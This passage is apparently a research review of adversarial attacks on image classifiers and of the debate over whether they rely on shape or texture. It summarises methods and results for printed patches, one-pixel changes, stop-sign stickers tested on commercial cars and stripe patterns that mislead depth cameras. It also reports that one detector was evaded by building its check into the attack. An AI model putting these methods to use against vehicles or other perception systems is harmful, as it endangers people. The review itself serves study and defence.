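| CNN trained on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CNN trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the small CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour measure gave a dimension of at least 500 for the confident sets and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. With only two settings per dimension, 20 dimensions would allow about a million combinations, and 3,060 would allow a number of combinations more than 900 digits long.

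The figure of 3,060 reflects how close the set of images the network confidently labels "cat" is to random noise, as much as it reflects the set's dimension. Every sample begins as random noise, which already varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million images of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063. The result is therefore what one would expect if the search hardly had to change the noise, which means that almost any static needs only a small change before the network confidently labels it "cat".

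An earlier method that does not start from noise also gave very high dimensions. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices of image space through training photographs and searched each slice for an image that the network confidently gave the chosen label. In a three-dimensional room, a random line usually misses another line, but a random plane usually meets it. Similarly, the dimension of a confident set can be estimated from the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably meets it. For CIFAR-10, the confident set for every label had more than 3,000 dimensions at a threshold of 50% confidence.

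CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, has no fixed list of labels, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose similarity to a phrase was at least 0.6 on CLIP's scale. The sets for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" and the gibberish "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had practically the same dimensions, and all the samples looked like noise. Evidently, a set can be this large even when the text is meaningless. However, the threshold is unusually high, since real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple matching phrase. The bedroom set would leave out most ordinary photographs of bedrooms, so it is a poor stand-in for CLIP's concept of a bedroom.

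### From dimension to distance

To show why a high dimension should make a network easy to attack, Salvatore and colleagues replace the confident set with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of dimension d. They place it at random among images with D pixel values between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d) ÷ 6 + [the larger of 0 and √(d ÷ 6) − R]²

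where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. The second covers the distance from the image to the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions.

In their simulation, D = 3,072 and the radii are spread evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. If d is 20, the first term is 3,052 ÷ 6, or about 509, and the second is zero because √(20 ÷ 6) is about 1.8, which is less than R. The ellipsoid is then hardly closer than another random image, whose expected squared distance is 512. If d is 3,060, the first term falls to 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, which gives a total of 13. This total is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a perfect ball. Salvatore and colleagues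 estimate about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, which is still only a tenth of the squared distance for a low-dimensional one.

Even 13 is too far for a standard attack, because a limit of 8/255 on each of 3,072 pixel values allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The ellipsoid illustrates why distance shrinks as dimension grows, but it does not show that adversarial images will lie within the usual limit.

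### Eighteen networks and the question of cause

Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional confident sets, down to a participation ratio of about 250. The squared distance from random noise to these sets rose from almost zero for the highest-dimensional to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional sets were recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals, and their sets had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

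This correlation fits the hypothesis that high dimension makes networks vulnerable, but it does not establish the cause, because the study compared existing networks, none of which was trained specifically to lower the dimension. Adversarial training could push the confident sets away from other images and lower their dimension only as a result. The sampling method adds to this doubt, because a search that starts from noise has more opportunity to lose the noise's high dimension when it has to move further.

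The fixed threshold of 90% confidence could also produce part of the difference in dimension. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects images with unusually high confidence for a robust network but typical confidence for a standard one.

Fort and colleagues had also found the opposite correlation, with higher-dimensional sets in networks that were more accurate and more resistant to random noise and other common image damage. Networks trained on shuffled labels had lower-dimensional sets. Both findings can be true, because resistance to random damage is different from resistance to an attack, but they make it unlikely that a lower dimension is always better. A convincing test would be to lower the dimension directly, keep the rest of the training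 the same, and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

### Photographs as a stand-in for human perception

The figures of 10 to 20 describe collections of photographs, but people also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and grainy pictures, which further weakens the comparison with people. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a little noise is added to any of its 3,072 pixel values, so in the strict geometric sense the set of images that people call cats extends in every direction. An equivalent measurement would start from static and search for images that people confidently call cats, but nobody can compute gradients through a human brain to guide that search.

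In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) altered noise until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a real photograph did. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. When the images were matched at the last layers of ten standard networks, people's accuracy was close to chance, although the networks still gave the images the same labels as the original photographs. This is stronger evidence that the networks differ from human vision than the dimension of a photograph collection is, because it measures what people recognise.

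Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made the images easier to recognise, though not as easy as photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robust accuracy and how recognisable the images were was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A network that resists adversarial attacks can therefore still label images that people do not recognise.

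### Unrecognisable images that keep the correct label

An attacker can also start with a photograph and distort it beyond recognition while the network continues to give the right answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by requiring the perturbation to be larger than a chosen minimum and lowering the loss for the correct label at each step instead of raising it. On CIFAR-10, the images became coloured noise while the network stayed 100% accurate, with almost 100% confidence.

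Borji tested these images on five people in a pilot study. Their accuracy was 85% on the clean pictures, 63% at a perturbation length of 5 and 8% at a length of 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The exact figures are very uncertain because there were so few participants and the 8% is based on only 12 judgements, but the overall decline is too steep to dismiss.

At the largest size, random noise of the same length reduced people's accuracy just as much, to 5%. The pilot therefore cannot show whether the attack hides objects any differently from noise. A second network, which Borji used as a rough substitute for human viewers, labelled 48.5% of the attacked images correctly at that size but only 14.5% of those with random noise, so some evidence for the right label had survived the attack, at least for another network. Much less survived in larger ImageNet photographs, where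 a second network still labelled only about 10% of the images correctly at a perturbation length of about 61.

Adversarial training did not prevent this. A network with 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still assigned the correct label to every attacked image, even at the largest perturbation. Detectors based on confidence caught none of the images made from the standard CNN, because its confidence on them was as high as on good photographs. A detector that compared the network's internal activity with its activity on training pictures caught all of them, but its detection rate fell to zero when Borji added that comparison to the attack's objective.

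## Stickers, patches and single pixels that change the classification

An attacker can change how a network labels a scene by adding a visible, localised pattern, called an adversarial patch, without altering the objects already there. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed one as a sticker on an ordinary colour printer. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker on the table, the network labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The same patch works in many different scenes, so an attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

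### Averaging over many scenes

The perturbation in the panda example fits a single photograph. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) points out that noise of this kind loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. To make a patch that would survive such changes, Brown and colleagues searched for the pattern p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

the average, over photographs x, positions l and transformations t, of log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))

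Here A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p resized and rotated according to t and pasted in at position l. In each round, the computer picks photographs, positions, sizes and angles at random and takes one gradient step towards "toaster", changing only the patch. A detail that helps against only one background or at one angle adds little to the average, so the search favours patterns that raise the network's score for "toaster" almost anywhere they are pasted.

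Because of the logarithm, improvements count most in scenes where the probability of "toaster" is low. Raising it from 1% to 2% in one scene adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds only 0.01. The method, called expectation over transformation, came from earlier work on 3D-printed objects, including a turtle that networks classified as a rifle.

For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random places in 400 test photographs. Patches made using four networks also worked against a fifth if they were large enough. The patches were more effective at making the networks answer "toaster" than a picture of a real toaster was. The printed sticker also had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

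### How a small region can outweigh the rest

Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how networks are trained on ImageNet. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is the most noticeable, or salient. A patch could then determine the classification by being more salient than any real object.

The way many CNNs combine evidence may explain how a small patch could change the classification. Their last filters produce a grid of results, often 7 by 7, and the network averages the evidence for each label over all 49 positions. In an invented example with two labels, a banana covers 20 positions, each with a "banana" score of 8, and every other score is zero. The average is 160 ÷ 49, or about 3.3, for "banana" and 0 for "toaster", which gives "banana" a probability of about 96%. If a patch in the background then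 produces a "toaster" score of 80 at four positions, the average for "toaster" rises to 320 ÷ 49, or about 6.5, and "toaster" has a probability of about 96%, although the evidence for the banana hasn't changed.

If the network counted positions instead of averaging scores, the banana would win by 20 to 4. It would also win if no position could contribute more than 10, because the average for "toaster" would then be only 0.8. Ordinary training does little to encourage such a limit, since few photographs contain a small pattern designed to push one score as high as possible. VGG16 combines its positions with learned weights instead of a plain average, but a few extreme values can dominate a weighted sum too.

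### Noise in a corner

In Brown and colleagues' tests, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work about 90% of the time, and a version disguised as a tie-dye pattern needed about 35%, according to estimates by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018). Their own patches in *LaVAN* were much smaller, at 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, or about 2% of the area. They usually put the patches in a corner to avoid covering the main object.

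Karmon and colleagues first made each patch for one photograph and one position. In 79% of cases, the network gave the label they had chosen with at least 90% confidence. Moving one of these patches by a single pixel brought back the original label. They then trained patches on random photographs and positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and tested 14 of them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The network ranked the chosen label first in 74.1% of the tests and gave it at least 90% confidence in 28.3%.

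Those figures are for patches whose colours a screen or printer could reproduce. When Karmon and colleagues let the pixel values go beyond the normal range, the chosen label came first in 89% of tests and the original label never did. They compare using such values to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. These patches cannot be printed, but they show how the network responds to extreme inputs.

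Some labels were also easier to produce than others, with "baseball" easy and "volcano" hard. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate an object with distinctive local details more easily than one that depends on its overall structure, though 14 labels are too few to confirm this. Many of the patches contained the chosen object's fur, eyes or beak, which affects whether people can guess the network's label.

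Karmon and colleagues also challenged the idea that the patch changes the label by being salient. They used gradients to alter each attacked image until the network gave the original label again, and recorded where the largest changes fell. If salience explained the patch's effect, they reasoned, most of the change should have been in the patch. But the 42-by-42 square with the largest total change overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, compared with about 2.7% for a randomly placed square and a corner patch.

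This result is little evidence of what caused the error. In the example with 49 positions, a one-point change at any position shifts the average by the same 1/49, even though four positions supply the whole "toaster" score. So the largest gradients need not fall on the patch. The patch still caused the wrong label, because the network classified the photograph correctly without it.

### A single pixel

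*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes only one pixel of an image. It chooses the pixel and its new colour by differential evolution, which, like the search for fooling images, needs no gradients. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates and makes new ones by combining the numbers of existing ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if it moves the network's probabilities further in the desired direction, and the search stops after at most 100 rounds.

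| Test images | Image size | Network | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 32 × 32 | three CNNs | 63.5% to 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original version | 32 × 32 | three CNNs | 22.6% to 35.2% |
| ImageNet | 227 × 227 | a version of the 2012 CNN | 16.0% |

The results on the original CIFAR-10 dataset are more informative than those on the Kaggle version, which comes from a public competition. The Kaggle version includes images with blurring, rotation and faulty pixels, and Su and colleagues also attacked images in it that the networks had misclassified before the attack. On the original dataset, they attacked only correctly classified images, and their success rates were much lower. The search settings also differed slightly, but the size of the drop suggests that many of the Kaggle images were already close to being classified differently.

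One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.002% of the ImageNet images used. On ImageNet, the winning wrong label had an average confidence of 22.9%, partly because the search lowered the probability of the correct label without favouring any particular replacement. The test used only 150 photographs, so the 16% success rate represents about 24 successes.

Some networks had many vulnerable pixels. On the Kaggle images, a search that changed random pixels to random colours succeeded on 49.7% of images for one network and 41.7% for another, but on only 15.6% for the third. Differential evolution therefore helped much more against some networks than others.

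Su and colleagues argue that their results weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. Changing one pixel is enough for some images, but the change is large, averaging 123 to 158 steps out of 255 in each colour. In the earlier example of a weighted sum with equal-sized weights, even changing a pixel from black to white would move the score by only about 0.05, compared with 10.5 for the faint pattern over the whole image. A one-pixel attack therefore succeeds only if the image is already close to another label or the network is unusually sensitive to that pixel. Adding up tiny changes is still a good explanation for the panda, and it describes a more dependable attack. In Su and colleagues' own comparison, the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel, changed more than 90% of labels on two CIFAR-10 networks.

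### A sticker as a separate object

In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, a person sees a banana, a notebook and a colourful sticker on a table. The sticker is visibly a separate object with its own edges, so nobody would treat its pattern as evidence about the fruit. Likewise, a person who noticed one odd pixel would probably blame dust or a faulty camera. An ordinary classifier adds up the evidence without a separate step that first assigns each piece to an object.

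The comparison is slightly unfair because the network has to describe the whole scene with one label. If a sticker looks somewhat like a toaster, "toaster" is a poor answer but not an absurd one. Brown and colleagues expected an object detector, which finds and labels each object separately, to label only the patch as a toaster, which would be closer to what a person does. The errors caused by the corner patches are harder to excuse, because the main object remained in full view and took up far more of the picture.

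A sticker on an object can also cover or break up the features that the network relies on, and the sticker doesn't need a special pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) attacked networks with ordinary stickers, choosing only their position and rotation. A person would usually still recognise the object easily.

### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. Like Brown and colleagues, they optimised the design over many conditions, but they used real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles as well as computer-generated changes.

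They attacked two CNNs they had trained to classify road signs, one on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the network classified the sign as the particular speed limit they had chosen.

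| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers forming the words "love" and "hate" | American signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The first network classified the unaltered sign correctly in every test, so the changes to the sign caused these errors. The "love" and "hate" stickers failed to change the classification five times, all at 10 feet or closer. Even when the changes to the sign worked, the network's confidence in the wrong label was often low. In one photograph of the abstract stickers, it assigned 37% confidence to "speed limit 45" and 31% to "stop".

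Karmon and colleagues considered the result less surprising than it looks, because many road signs are little more than blocks of solid colour, which rectangular stickers disrupt. A person can still read the word "STOP" and see the sign's eight sides, but a classifier trained on only 17 kinds of sign, as the American one was, can get most answers right without using either.

The tests also favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both networks and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it in the expected way. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the chosen speed limit appeared in about 70% of tests on the American network and 60% on the German one. The networks still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of tests, respectively.

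### Tests on commercial cars

A car's software has to find a sign in the whole scene, not just classify a cropped picture of it, and it sees the sign many times as the car drives past. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection soon after the first sticker experiments, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also reports that the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions.

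Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, driving four recent car models from major brands at 5 miles per hour past stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. They recreated three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and aimed to stop each car from displaying the sign at all. They made every sticker using one of two publicly available detectors, without access to the car's own software.

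Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers' tests on other networks was 51.6%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred to other networks only 18.9% of the time in the original tests. The attack with the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, so success against research networks was a poor guide to which attack would work on which car.

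Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory explains many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others, the chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Even with a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it has about a 65% chance of working at least once.

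But memory cannot explain the whole pattern, because the only car without it resisted all six versions of the stop-sign attack, and the car that failed twice had it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too. The study shows that attacks made for public networks rarely work on these products, but an attack designed with knowledge of a particular car's software might succeed more often. The tests took place in bright sunshine at very low speed, with only three runs for each combination.

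### Stripes and the distance to an obstacle

Repeated patterns can cause a different kind of error, in which a machine misjudges how far away something is. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes work led by Sara Rampazzi on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two views taken side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, is larger for nearby objects. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, depth is inversely proportional to disparity:

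depth = focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras ÷ disparity

The software finds the disparity by taking a small part of one image and looking for the best match along the same row of the other. Stripes can produce several equally good matches. For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart, a surface 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8, 16 and 20 pixels fit just as well and correspond to depths of 15, 7.5 and 6 metres. The same stripes can therefore make an obstacle seem closer or farther away than it is.

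Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause similar errors without an attacker.

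A small area of stripes does not always have this effect. In *DepthVanish* (Xing and colleagues, 2025), the estimated distance to a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 metres, close to the true distance of 7 metres. Xing and colleagues had to adjust the pattern's structure before their patches reliably misled stereo networks and commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras. The University of Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

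Since conventional algorithms make the same mistake, misleading features learned in training cannot be the whole cause. The two images are consistent with several distances. People can make this error too. In the wallpaper illusion, the two eyes settle on neighbouring copies of a repeated motif, and the wall appears nearer or farther away than it is. Rampazzi's team therefore tried to deal with the ambiguity itself instead of training on more examples. They changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns.

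## A cat with the skin of an elephant: texture against shape

Many fooling images and patches show part of an object's surface, such as stitching or fur, but not its overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks also rely on surface pattern when they classify ordinary photographs, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two choices were a lemur and a black swan. People nearly always classify such pictures by shape.

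### How the mixed images were made

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were typically close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they often used photographs of many copies of the object side by side, because something like a bottle has no surface pattern of its own. They kept only images that all four CNNs in their study classified correctly.

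They combined the two sets by style transfer, a technique that compares images through the filter responses of a CNN. The computer adjusts a picture until the CNN's responses at each position resemble those for the cat photograph, while the statistics of the responses, regardless of position, resemble those for the elephant skin. The resulting picture keeps the cat's outline and eyes but has an elephant-like surface. Images like this, in which two kinds of evidence point to different labels, are called cue-conflict images. The set had 1,280 images, and the analysis left out 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

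Ten people classified the images in a dark room. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit feedback in the visual system and so make the comparison with one-directional CNNs fairer. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer, and their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

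The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The 2012 CNN of Krizhevsky and colleagues scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG16 17.2%.

The formula doesn't show how often a network gives neither answer. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained their own ResNet-50, which chose the shape for 11.7% of these images and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 ÷ 60.1, or 19.5%, but it chose some other category for the remaining 39.9%.

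Geirhos and colleagues had also tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. The researchers made the mixed images, which look more like photographs, to try to avoid this problem.

### Training on restyled photographs

To test whether CNNs can classify by shape, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph with the colours and brushwork of a randomly chosen painting. Shape still mostly predicted the label after this change, but texture no longer did. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not force it to prefer texture.

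The retrained network also put the right label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. The standard network did so for only 16.4% of restyled pictures. This comparison slightly favors the retrained network, because it started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs. The retrained network also handled most kinds of image damage better than the standard one, but not blur.

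Hermann and colleagues traced part of the preference for texture to a routine step in training. Programmers usually train the network on a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, enlarged to full size. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When the researchers used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, colour changes, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. On ImageNet, then, a network that relies more on texture often classifies more images correctly.

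The order in which a network sees different kinds of image also matters. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop in children. This training produced a shape bias of 85%, compared with 34% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from the changes in contrast sensitivity. Networks trained with these changes reached 73%, while those trained only with the changes in sharpness reached 41%.

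### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers often describe results like these by saying that a network "is biased towards texture". This can mean that the network follows texture when texture and shape conflict, that its accuracy on ordinary photographs depends mainly on texture, or that it holds little information about shape. One of these can be true without the others. A network might follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet classify ordinary photographs almost as well without it. It might also detect an object's shape in its middle layers but not use it to produce the answer.

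The mixed images measure only which cue wins, and critics doubt that they measure even that fairly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to them:

- The texture images contain shapes. A texture made of clocks, for example, includes round faces and hands, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to local shape.
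- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. CNNs combine evidence from the whole picture, so the texture has an advantage in area.
- People answered by clicking icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

The first two objections are strong. They also fit a control experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker with these images. The objection about icons is harder to judge. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and name the texture. The participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). That suggests a strong habit of using shape, but these participants clicked the same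 icons. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names, but their experiment did not include mixed images, so it cannot show how much the icons mattered.

### Cleaner images and a different score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the mixed images are hard to recognise. They asked people to name either the shape or the texture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could use all 1,000 labels, they ranked the shape's label first for 4% of the images and the texture's label first for 21%.

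Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. In one test, they stored the weights of ResNet networks with less and less precision, down to 2 bits each. The networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the mixed images rose. On Kim and colleagues' own images, the networks' response to both cues declined, which is a more plausible result for a damaged network.

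Their replacement has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes, including hourglass, are ones that people recognise mainly by shape, and ten, including strawberry, are ones they recognise mainly by texture. Each image isolates one cue. The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking:

sensitivity = the average over images of 1 ÷ (rank of the correct label)

If the correct label ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.50. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

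This result shows that the large texture preference found with the mixed images comes partly from how those images were made. It does not prove that ResNet-50 has no preference for texture, because the new images don't put the cues in conflict. The score compares how well a network recognises each cue alone. It also depends on which classes the researchers chose, since an easier set of shapes would raise the shape score.

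### Conflicts in newer networks

Newer networks follow shape more often than the early CNNs did. Gavrikov and colleagues reported a shape bias of about 60% on the original mixed images for one large version of CLIP, the network that matches images with text. They also tested vision-language models that answer questions, and most scored between 53% and 74%. Changing the wording of the instructions moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, still well below the human 96%.

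Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a different conflict in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They combined the coarse, blurry content of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the object in the coarse content 79.5% of the time. Four vision-language models, from the Gemma 4, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5 families, did so between 42% and 60% of the time.

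The same models agreed with people when a different pair of cues conflicted. An image can be broken down into waves, each with a strength and a position. The positions largely determine where edges fall, while the strengths reflect how much coarse and fine detail there is. When the researchers combined the strengths from one photograph with the positions from another, people followed the positions 97.4% of the time and the four models did so more than 99% of the time. These models therefore do not simply follow image statistics at the expense of structure, though they give more weight to fine detail than people do.

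### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured what accuracy depends on by weakening one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and counting how many correct answers remained. They removed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

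Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of names, with an extra button for unclear images. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
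| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment had made this look like a reliance on texture. Better training with the same design nearly halved the loss from shuffling the small tiles. CLIP's results were closest to people's in every column.

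Shuffling small tiles disrupts local shape, but it also moves the parts of the object around, mixes pieces of object and background, and creates false edges where the tiles meet. Some modern training methods also cut out or mix parts of images, so some networks may already have been trained on similar damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the artificial edges and the possible effect of training.

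The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Smoothing away texture hurt ResNet-50 much more when it was trained on aerial and satellite images than when it was trained on ordinary photographs. This makes sense because fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface pattern. On most of the medical image collections, removing colour did a lot of damage.

### Matching the damage

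When researchers suppress a cue, a larger loss of accuracy may mean that they removed more of the evidence, not that the network relies more on the cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a common scale for how much evidence is removed.

Burgert and colleagues had checked their methods by measuring changes in edges and fine detail. Jiang and colleagues point out that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the edge scores, although the object is as easy to recognise as before. Their own index asks how well the categories can still be told apart, and they calculate it without a neural network:

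1. They divide each image in three ways, into one, four and 16 regions, which gives 21 regions in all. In each region they measure the strength of detail at different scales and orientations, using small wave-like patterns called wavelets.
2. They reduce the measurements to at most 512 numbers per image, then find up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories of unaltered photographs.
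3. They calculate the same combinations for the altered photographs and compare the separation.

The separation, J, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of images within their categories. The damage index is then

damage = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(unaltered images)

If J falls from 4 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to remove texture and warped them with a flexible grid to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

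Matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different removal methods. Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping even before any matching, with each method at one typical setting. ResNet-50 kept 64% after blurring and 72% after warping. Unlike shuffling tiles, warping leaves neighbouring pieces connected. Blurring weakens edges much more than the filter that Burgert and colleagues used, so some of the loss from blurring could come from damage to shape.

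The index also depends on the handcrafted measurements, which record where in the picture each detail lies, so warping could count as severe damage because it moves details from one region to another. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere and may be little affected by this movement. The index would then overstate the damage from warping and make the networks look more dependent on texture than they are. Jiang and colleagues got broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but a better check would use different image measurements. They also fitted the index to the same 800 photographs they used as the baseline, so part of the original separation may reflect chance details of those photographs.

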